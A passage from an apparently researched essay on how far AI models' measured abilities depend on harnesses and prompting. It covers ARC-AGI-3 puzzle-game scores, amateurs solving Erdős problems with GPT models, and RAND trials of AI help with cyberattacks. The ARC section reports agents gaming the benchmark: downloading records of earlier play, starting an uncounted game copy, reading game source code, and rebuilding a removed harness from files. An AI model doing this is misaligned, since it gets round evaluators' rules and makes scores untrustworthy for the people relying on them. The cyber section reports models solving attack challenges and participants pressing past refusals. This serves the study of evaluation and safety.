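| 9 July | NOOA (NVIDIA) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.1% | $332 |
| 15 July | baseline1 (Sergey Rodionov) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | $400 |
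| 19 July | Retrodict | not stated | 99.9% | $654 |
| 29 July | Tycho | Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | $2,986 |

The costs are hard to compare because Rodionov ran his agent through ChatGPT subscriptions, which are far cheaper than paying for each token. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) estimates that his near-perfect runs would have cost $13,600 to $15,500 at list prices, and puts OPINE-World at $12,400 to $15,200. By these estimates, the Tycho system was one of the cheaper ones.

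Some of the rise from March to July came from better models, so the leaderboard can't show what the harnesses contributed. A comparison that keeps the model fixed is more useful.

### One model from 13% to 99%

Several groups ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games. Its default score, in the official harness, was 13.3%. OpenAI got 38.3% by turning on two settings, NVIDIA's harness reached 85.1%, and Rodionov's agent reached about 99%. NVIDIA's entry appeared on 9 July and Rodionov's on 15 July, before OpenAI explained the low official score on 29 July.

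#### Two settings that restored the model's memory

OpenAI's researchers did not understand why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at small puzzle games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work the game out again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

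The first setting, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The second, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. Together they almost tripled the score and reduced the number of tokens the model wrote to about a sixth. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two settings.

This 25-point gain is the clearest elicitation gap in the ARC-AGI-3 results. The settings contain nothing about games, and OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in explaining away a poor result, but it changed only how much the model could see of its own work.

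OpenAI's claim to have beaten Claude Opus 5 is weaker, because the two models' scores probably come from different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with 30.2% for Opus 5. The 30.2% was probably for the semi-private games, because it quadrupled the previous record, which was apparently GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% on those games.

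#### Code and a memory store

In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026) describe NOOA, a general framework for agents that act by writing Python. For ARC-AGI-3, they added about 50 lines of instructions telling the agent to write a small simulator of the game. One function extracts the few facts that matter from the grid, and another predicts how an action will change them. After each turn, the agent compares the prediction with the result and corrects the program. Once it judges the simulator reliable, it can search there for a winning sequence of moves without taking any actions in the real game.

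With GPT-5.6 Sol, NOOA completed 170 of the 183 public levels within a two-hour limit. Furgale and colleagues call the rise from 13.3% to 85.1% a 6.4-fold harness effect, but add that the budgets differed and the comparison is only indicative. The 6.4-fold figure also includes some improvement that OpenAI got from two settings rather than from NOOA. NOOA's score is 2.2 times the 38.3% reached with those settings.

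With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 50.2% when it had a searchable memory store in which it could save, link and look up its own notes, and 38.4% when it kept the same kind of notes in plain text files. With the memory store but simpler instructions that didn't ask for a simulator, it scored 41.7%. Each figure comes from one run over the 25 games, so the exact differences may not hold, but the memory store seems to have mattered at least as much as the simulator.

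#### Rodionov's ablation

In May, Rodionov (2026) described his first agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*. It scored 58.1% with GPT-5.5, a model that had scored close to zero on the official test. The agent was Codex with a small control program around it. Like NOOA, it wrote a simulator of each game in Python. The simulator also had to reproduce every recorded frame exactly, and the agent had to keep simplifying it, on the view that a simple explanation is more likely to hold on the next level.

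A combined system like this doesn't show which part is responsible for the results. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, therefore built four versions. The first only had to keep a written description of how the game worked. The second also had to maintain a simulator, the third added the regular simplification, and the fourth added the exact checks along with ready-made templates and tools. "High", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how long the model reasons, from shortest to longest.

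| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | With simulator | With simplification | With exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 92.3% | not tested | not tested | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0% | not tested | not tested | 98.8% |

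The full version always came first, but often narrowly. Requiring a simulator made GPT-5.5 worse at both settings, presumably because writing it took effort away from playing. Changing the model or its reasoning effort usually made more difference than changing the version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, the simplest version completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, against 17,135 for the human baseline, and used less than a third of the computing of the full version by Rodionov's measure. (The GPT-5.6 Sol runs used a newer control program and a newer Codex, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rows above them.)

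The simulator can't explain most of the gap between OpenAI's 38.3% and Rodionov's 99%, because the simplest version scored 96.0%. That version could still run Python, save files and write throwaway programs, and Codex kept the whole game in one conversation. It also had general advice on how to approach an unknown game and a limit of 1,500 actions per level, usually far above the official cut-off. These experiments don't separate the effects of the code tools, the advice and the extra actions.

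Wu (2026), in *Kepler*, tried to run a control without his harness, which is similar to Rodionov's. The control failed because the agents could still reach files on the computer and rebuilt the harness from them. Wu also found that adding stricter rules for how the agent used its actions lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 97.8% to 94.0%, partly because two of the rules contradicted each other and left the agent stuck.

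Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of using a simulator, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. An agent that decided for itself when to have a simulator built scored 88.5%. Automatic repair after every wrong prediction made the simulators much more accurate, but the agent scored only 83.1%. Even with a simulator that predicts every frame correctly, an agent may not know what it has to do to win. Each score comes from a single run, so the five-point gap could be partly luck, but it fits Rodionov's finding that forcing the agent to model the game doesn't always help.

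### How much of the score belongs to the harness builder

ARC Prize doesn't accept harness results as evidence of general ability because a harness can contain knowledge about one game, or about this type of game. The score then partly reflects what the person who wrote the harness knew.

An entry can get a near-perfect score on games that anyone can study in advance with no contribution from the model. ARC Prize demonstrated this by entering its own leaderboard. Its launch paper describes an open-source harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Its entry, "Human Intelligence Harness", which ARC Prize describes as having maximum human intelligence built into it, scored 95.3% and outscored every other entry until mid-July.

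Rodionov's and NVIDIA's harnesses each used the same prompts for every game and contained no rules or solutions for any of them. But the instructions reflected knowledge about the type of game, such as the advice to treat every batch of moves as an experiment. Rodionov developed his first version mostly on a single public game, which limited how closely he could fit it to the rest. He developed later versions after seeing results on all 25 public games, so those games aren't held-out tasks for those versions.

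ARC Prize also tested whether harnesses carry over to new games. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran them on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that gains on games the builders have seen don't carry over to unseen ones.

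The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because TR87 wasn't one of the three games either, yet the harness raised the model from nothing to near-human efficiency on it. The harness failed to do so on BP35, so its benefit was unreliable, but it did extend beyond the games used to build it. BP35 wasn't too hard for all language models, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in Rodionov's agent four months after the launch.

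OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, scored only 5.2% when ARC Prize gave it memory and the ability to run code. This suggests that general tools weren't enough and that the successful harnesses benefited a lot from advice about the games. But the leaderboard doesn't list the model OpenClaw used, and the entry dates from May, before the leaderboard's first results with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodionov's simplest version, which is also mainly a general coding agent, scored 34% with the older GPT-5.4. A weak model or a poor adaptation could explain OpenClaw's low score as easily as the lack of specialised advice could.

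Some evidence suggests that specialised tools can hurt performance. Tufa Labs, a prize winner in ARC Prize's 2026 competition for open-source systems, used a small open-weight model that writes its own Python. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-crafted tools made its agent worse, and that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images. Models can also write useful tools themselves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3% to 77.5% when it could change its whole harness as it played.

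#### Ways to get a high score without learning a game

Some high scores on the public games don't measure what the benchmark is for, which is learning a game at first sight.

Agents can get answers from outside normal play. In an early version of Rodionov's test, GPT-5.5 apparently found a game's real name and downloaded a record of earlier play. An older GPT-5.4 run seems to have started a second copy of a game to try moves without having them counted. Rodionov discarded the results, removed every mention of ARC from the agent's computer and cut off its internet access. Wu discarded a perfect run after finding that the agent had read the games' source code. GPT-5.6 Sol was also released after the public games, so it may have been trained on them, in which case hiding their names would not stop it from recognising them.

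Rerunning games and keeping only the better scores inflates the average. Suppose a model scores 50% or 100% on a game with equal probability. Its true average is 75%, but rerunning each 50% result once and keeping the better score raises the reported average to 87.5%. Lehmann and colleagues point out that the Schema harness reached 98.98% this way. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, then reran every game below 80% with the stronger Claude Fable 5.

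An agent can also learn a game through actions that don't count toward its score. In Wu's system, the agent first works out a game, then replays it from the start for the score. Opus 5 scored 100% this way with 7,292 actions on the scored levels, but Wu's logs contain at least 13,688 actions. The official test would have counted the exploration. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) goes further by letting models read manuals written by other models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4% after studying GPT-5.6's manuals, which shows that it can follow a good manual but is little evidence that it could have learned the games alone.

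Wu concludes that public scores no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. In his final runs with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 48 of 50 game results were exactly 100%.

It's unclear whether the public games are easier than the others. The launch paper describes them as intentionally easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol's official results, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the launch paper better. Either way, strong results on the public games don't show how the same agents would do on other games. Rodionov acknowledges this, writing that his results show only that GPT-5.6 Sol has saturated the public set.

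### The same gap on games that nobody could study

The strongest evidence against ARC Prize's objection came from its own tests on the semi-private games. After OpenAI published its two-settings result, Chollet accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers but ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. The Decoder reads this as a concession that the official test had put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. Using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even, but Chollet thought that acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

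ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The standard harness is minimal, is the same for every company, and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness keeps the model's private reasoning and compacts long histories, as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results for the semi-private games and the cost of each run.

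| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

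ARC Prize's headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best result from each harness and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the two harnesses differ by 36 to 81 points. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same at every setting when the harness preserved its memory, but its score depended heavily on the setting when the harness did not. A tester who ran only the low setting without preserved memory would have reported that the model fails most of the benchmark. The harness that preserved memory was also cheaper at every setting.

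These results avoid the main weaknesses of the community scores. The games weren't public, OpenAI hadn't designed the settings for them, and ARC Prize ran the tests. OpenAI might still have trained GPT-6 Astra on similar games. ARC Prize suspects that such training happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions of the benchmark, because Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in an ARC-AGI puzzle although the prompt hadn't included the colour code. But GPT-6 Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so such training can't by itself explain why it scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in the other.

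A better explanation is that the standard harness suits the model badly. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so a test that removes that reasoning measures them under conditions they weren't trained for. Such a test is legitimate, and ARC Prize still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes, but the result isn't a good estimate of how well the models will perform for customers.

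ARC Prize now plans to report both scores, clearly labelled, because they measure different things. The standard harness score compares models through the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is the better default for predicting what users will do with a model, since many users have those features switched on without knowing it.

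The agents that scored 85% and 99% with GPT-5.6 Sol played only the public games, so the semi-private tests don't show how much of those scores was due to the people who built the harnesses. GPT-6 Astra, however, did much of what the builders had prescribed without being told to. It invented a shorthand in its notes for objects, rules and planned moves. When ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run programs, it wrote its own simulators and search tools for each game. For a maze game, it also wrote a program to predict the patrols' movements and another to check those predictions against what it saw. In the Provider Adapter harness at max effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

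The gap between the two harnesses remained in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

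On the public games, elaborate harnesses now add very little to the score. Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Every combination of model and method averaged at least 98.7%, even when the agent only reasoned about the game and built no simulator. The GPT-6.2 models still used fewer actions with a simulator. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 100% on all 25 games for about $31. Less than four months earlier, Opus 5 had cost $2,986. Sol's cost was about $1.24 a game, compared with the roughly $12.78 that ARC Prize had paid its human testers for each game they tried.

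## Amateurs and unsolved mathematics problems, 2025 and 2026

High scores on the public ARC games left some doubt about whether the models had seen the answers before. An unsolved mathematics problem has no answer to copy, so a correct solution is better evidence of what a model can do. But many problems listed as unsolved had been solved long ago.

Most of the problems amateurs tried came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began collecting them on a website in 2023. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. "Open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

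That autumn the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of these problems, and it pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more, as Scientific American reports. In October GPT-5 briefly got credit for solving open problems, but heise online's *Creative solution* reports that the solutions were already in the literature.

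Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college without finishing, met on a Discord server about AI. In December 2025 they began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Barreto says the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they led it to believe the problem was easier than it was. On Christmas morning he announced a solution to problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

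On 4 January 2026 the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes 728 as minor and within reach of known methods. It adds that problem 397, solved around the same time, had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

### One prompt for a 60-year-old conjecture

Price was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics when he gave problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model that can reason for over an hour before it answers, in April 2026. He didn't know the problem's history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*.

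The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up

1/(*a* log *a*)

for every member *a*, using natural logarithms. The example scores about 0.91. The set of all primes scores about 1.64, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores higher. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues had also conjectured that sets of large numbers must score less. If every member is at least *x*, the highest possible score should fall towards 1 as *x* grows. Lichtman tried to prove this too, but could only bring the limit down to 1.399.

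Price told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of whether it could write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and asked for a full proof or disproof. The prompt, which a commenter quotes in pr337h4m's Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, didn't mention that the problem was unsolved. The model reasoned for 80 minutes and 17 seconds, and it needed about 30 minutes more to write up the proof as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

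Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps a public record of AI's work on Erdős problems. He said the people who had looked at this one "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They had all begun with the same standard steps. He thinks the problem may have been easier than expected and that a kind of mental block had kept people from solving it.

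*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Tao, 2026) explains what the model did differently. The argument starts with a large number and keeps dividing it by randomly chosen factors until only 1 is left. Each number in this chain divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can include at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of including each of the set's members therefore add up to at most 1. If the chain includes each large number *a* with a probability close to 1/(*a* log *a*), the score can't be much above 1.

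Earlier proofs had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, so 12 became 4. This favours numbers whose largest prime factor is small, and the basic version of the argument gives a limit of about 1.78 instead of 1. The new proof in effect chooses among the prime powers that divide the number, giving each power of a prime *p* a weight of log *p*. It divides 12 by 3 with a probability of log 3/log 12, or 44%, and by 2 or 4 with a probability of 28% each. That removes the bias. Mathematicians in neighbouring fields knew the formula behind these weights well, but nobody had applied it to this question. (The description in terms of random chains is a tidier version that people worked out afterwards.)

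Price's prompt contained no mathematical hint, so the idea came from the model. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, 2026) attributes the first proof to an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro. A similar run proved another conjecture that Erdős made with the same two colleagues. Both proofs are strong evidence of a latent capability, since a plain request was enough and every subscriber was using the same weights.

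Price needed help from others to turn the output into accepted mathematics. He sent it to Barreto, who recognised its importance and contacted specialists. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant.

After the news spread, other people in the Hacker News thread tried the prompt. One reported that the newer GPT-5.5 Pro produced a proof in 17 minutes, while another, on ChatGPT's free plan, did not get close to one. Some commenters thought the prompt's ban on searching was decisive because it kept the model from learning that the problem was open. That fits Barreto's experience with GPT-5.2, but nobody in the thread ran the prompt both with and without the ban.

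### A problem that an earlier test had missed

Barreto and Price also obtained the first solution to a problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. The benchmark consists of research questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. The problem they solved came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson.

The problem concerns hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points with a list of groups of those points. Each selection of groups has a count, which is the number of points that lie in exactly one of the selected groups. For a given *n*, the aim is to build a hypergraph with as many points as possible, where every point is in at least one group and no selection has a count above *n*. For *n* = 2, three points with the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} meet these conditions. Each group alone has a count of 2, and so do both together, because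 point 2 is in both groups and isn't counted.

Brian and Larson had a construction whose number of points, *k*(*n*), starts from *k*(1) = 1. For a larger *n*, split *n* into two whole numbers that are equal or differ by one, and call the smaller one *a* and the other *b*. Then

*k*(*n*) = *a* + *k*(*a*) + *k*(*b*).

For *n* = 20 the formula gives 60 points, but people already knew of examples with 64. The challenge was to write a program that beats the formula by a constant factor, starting no later than *n* = 15. In Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian estimates that five to ten mathematicians had made a serious attempt and that an expert would need one to three months.

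Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro on the benchmark before the model's release, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved none of the problems. Barreto and Price then got a solution to Brian's problem from the same model, and another user, Geby Jaff, got one shortly afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Brian confirmed the first solution. He had wondered whether its approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out.

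One reader objected that this was "Clever Hans territory", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The reader's point was that two skilled prompters and the mathematician who posed the problem had together coaxed out the answer. Epoch AI then finished building its own general harness and ran six models on the problem, four times each, which largely answers the objection.

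| Model | Correct solutions in four runs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (max) | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 |

So three companies' public models could solve the problem without Barreto and Price. Provided the harness kept them from finding the published solution, the models had the ability all along, but hardly anyone had asked them to use it. Epoch AI's pre-release test probably included Brian's problem, but the failure there was weak evidence of inability, because a model that succeeds half the time also fails half of all single attempts. The zeros for the three older models are also weak evidence, since a model with a one-in-four chance of success would fail four times in a row about 32% of the time.

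The runs tested only whether a model could produce a working program. Epoch AI didn't check whether Gemini, Opus or the standard GPT-5.4 could also write a full proof of the general result, as GPT-5.4 Pro had done for Barreto and Price.

### Who checks the proofs

Brian's problem is unusually convenient because a computer can check a particular hypergraph. Most open problems call for a general proof, which an amateur may be unable to judge. Price told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. He gives each one to a new chat, asks it to look for errors, and repeats this until the proof seems sound. Barreto then helps him find mathematicians willing to read it.

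Such readers are scarce. Bloom complains that people now post 100- to 200-page papers that no human has read or will read, in which AI found the proof, checked it and wrote the text.

A proof assistant such as Lean offers a more reliable check. The user, or another AI system, rewrites the proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program tests every step. Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, to check the proof of problem 728 in this way. Math Inc. used its own system to formalise the proof of problem 1196.

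Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the question Erdős meant. In one case, a Google DeepMind agent worked on a problem about the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that the agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while the problem remains open under a third. An amateur who can't follow the mathematics may not notice such a difference.

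Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it, and "digesting" it, which means understanding the idea and relating it to other work. For problem 1196, AI tools made generating and verifying the proof very fast. Digesting it still needed experts, and produced most of the further results in the joint paper.

### How often attempts fail

People announce successes and seldom report failures, so the success rate can't be calculated from published solutions. To correct for this, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the database showed a success rate of 1% to 2% in early 2026, with the successes mostly on easier problems.

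Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. It solved four by itself and found forgotten solutions to nine more in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since the 13 include the nine found in the literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 were open.

According to the same survey, Tao's record lists 57 results that AI produced with little human help and for which nobody has identified comparable literature. It lists another 24 for which somebody later identified comparable work, so roughly three in ten of the results that first looked new had a published counterpart. The true share could be higher because some old papers may still be undiscovered. The record also includes partial and unverified results.

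Repeated runs on one problem show how much a single attempt depends on luck. Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a problem for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the answers are known to the problem writers but not to the models. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 on that tier ten extra times, and one run solved his problem, which no model had done before. Naskręcki examines eleven runs in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*. Only one was correct. Three of the others gave a number 6% to 7% too high, and two gave zero. The correct run described its answer as "our best guess", and the wrong ones also expressed uncertainty, so a user without the answer key could not have used confidence to pick the right answer from the eleven.

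Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark fixes the number of attempts in advance. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting Erdős conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none. One of them, GPT-5.5, is newer than the model that solved problem 1196, so Price's success was a poor guide to what a public model would do with a typical hard problem. The scores may somewhat understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean.

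With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four, but settled two more in only one attempt out of three. It made 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 of the remaining problems. An evaluator can therefore expect a second or third attempt to matter a great deal on some problems and make no difference on many.

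### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to test models on research questions whose answers were not online. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from their own work, and they kept the answers encrypted for about a week. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the AI systems the organisers tried gave confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. One of those two closely matched an existing proof. Barreto said he was "somewhat disappointed".

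AI companies did better with their own systems. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in the judgment of most of the experts consulted, though the experts were divided on one. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI describes running an unreleased model on all ten. The company first thought that six of the model's solutions were probably right, then five. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model along the way and kept incomplete records.

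The companies used different models, more elaborate harnesses and, in OpenAI's case, human help, so the difference between two and five or six cannot be treated as an elicitation gap. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) also describes the February round as an informal experiment in which the organisers enforced no rules and graded no solutions.

The organizers ran the second round themselves, from March to June, and admitted only publicly available models. Nature reported that OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic groups supplied the other systems. Thirty referees judged the proofs without knowing who had submitted them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, up from two in the first round. The problems were new, so the increase isn't an exact measure of progress, but by June public models could clearly do some research-level mathematics.

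### Users' finds and laboratories' finds

Bloom was surprised that in the first months of 2026 most new results on his site came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups were working on the same problems. One likely reason is that the hobbyists tried many problems and the models had abilities that no one had looked for.

The balance changed on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a far more famous problem than 1196. On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results from Astra, which was then unreleased. In October OpenAI published over 700 proofs at once. By the end of that month, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures Bloom had chosen in August, many of them through those proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

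Users couldn't run the models behind these results, so the results don't show that users had overlooked a capability. To find out whether an older public model could have solved the same problems, someone would have to run it on them, as Epoch AI did with Brian's. This becomes harder once a solution is public, because newer models may have trained on it.

The Jacobian conjecture, which was disproved in July 2026, is harder to classify. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a point's coordinates into new ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* adds that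 experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

Others could check the short formula within hours. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it in the proof assistant Isabelle, and separate Lean checks appeared the same day. The paper notes that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew in the announcement with "prompting the question", which could mean that Mathew suggested the problem or that he wrote the prompt.

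Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge works at Anthropic and Harvard, so he was neither an amateur nor an outsider. The details of his prompting were not public when Monash Lens covered the result in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. Anyone can read Price's chat log and see that he gave the model no mathematical help. Without a similar record for the Jacobian counterexample, readers could verify the answer but couldn't tell how much of the search the mathematicians had guided.

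## Cases in which users got less than the model could give

Price's proof and the near-perfect ARC scores became famous because they were successes, so they are little evidence of what most users get. Randomised trials give better evidence because the researchers decide who gets the model and count failures as well as successes.

### Novice hackers with a chatbot, then with an agent

AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled people attack computer systems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with a technical background. They worked on capture-the-flag challenges that formed three chains, each a complete attack. Half the participants could use AI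 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate among novices was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and among technical participants it was 5 points higher.

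An 18-point difference would matter a great deal if real, but a trial this small can hardly detect it. If half of the participants were novices, with about 39 in each group, and about half of them finished, the margin of error on the difference would be around 22 points either way. The result therefore rules out novices becoming competent attackers, but it doesn't rule out substantial help.

AI helped novices mostly on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, without making them much better at every later task. Models also refused requests from half of the people with AI access, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models' safeguards as well as their abilities.

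In June 2026 Sperisen and colleagues, also at RAND, reported that Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour. Participants in the trial had had up to eight hours. The full set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program hung.

Both the model and the way of using it changed between RAND's two studies. In the first, participants typed questions into a chatbot and carried out the steps themselves, while in the second, Claude Code ran commands and read the results itself. RAND didn't test Opus 4.6 as a chatbot or the 2025 models as agents, so we can't tell from these studies how much each change mattered.

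Other evidence suggests that both mattered. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of how long cyber time horizons take to double from 8 months to 4.7. About six months separate GPT-5 from Opus 4.6, so horizons would have grown by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.4. That is a real improvement, but GPT-5, which some of RAND's participants were using, was already much better at hacking than the trial suggests. It had beaten most human teams when it ran as an agent in Palisade's experiment.

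An agent also uses far more compute than a chat does. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of compute improved performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau. Someone who types a question every few minutes uses too little compute to get much of this improvement.

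At least one run in the follow-up didn't start from scratch, which weakens the follow-up slightly. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. They treat this as a warning about systems that have been broken into before.

### Doctors and patients who scored below the model

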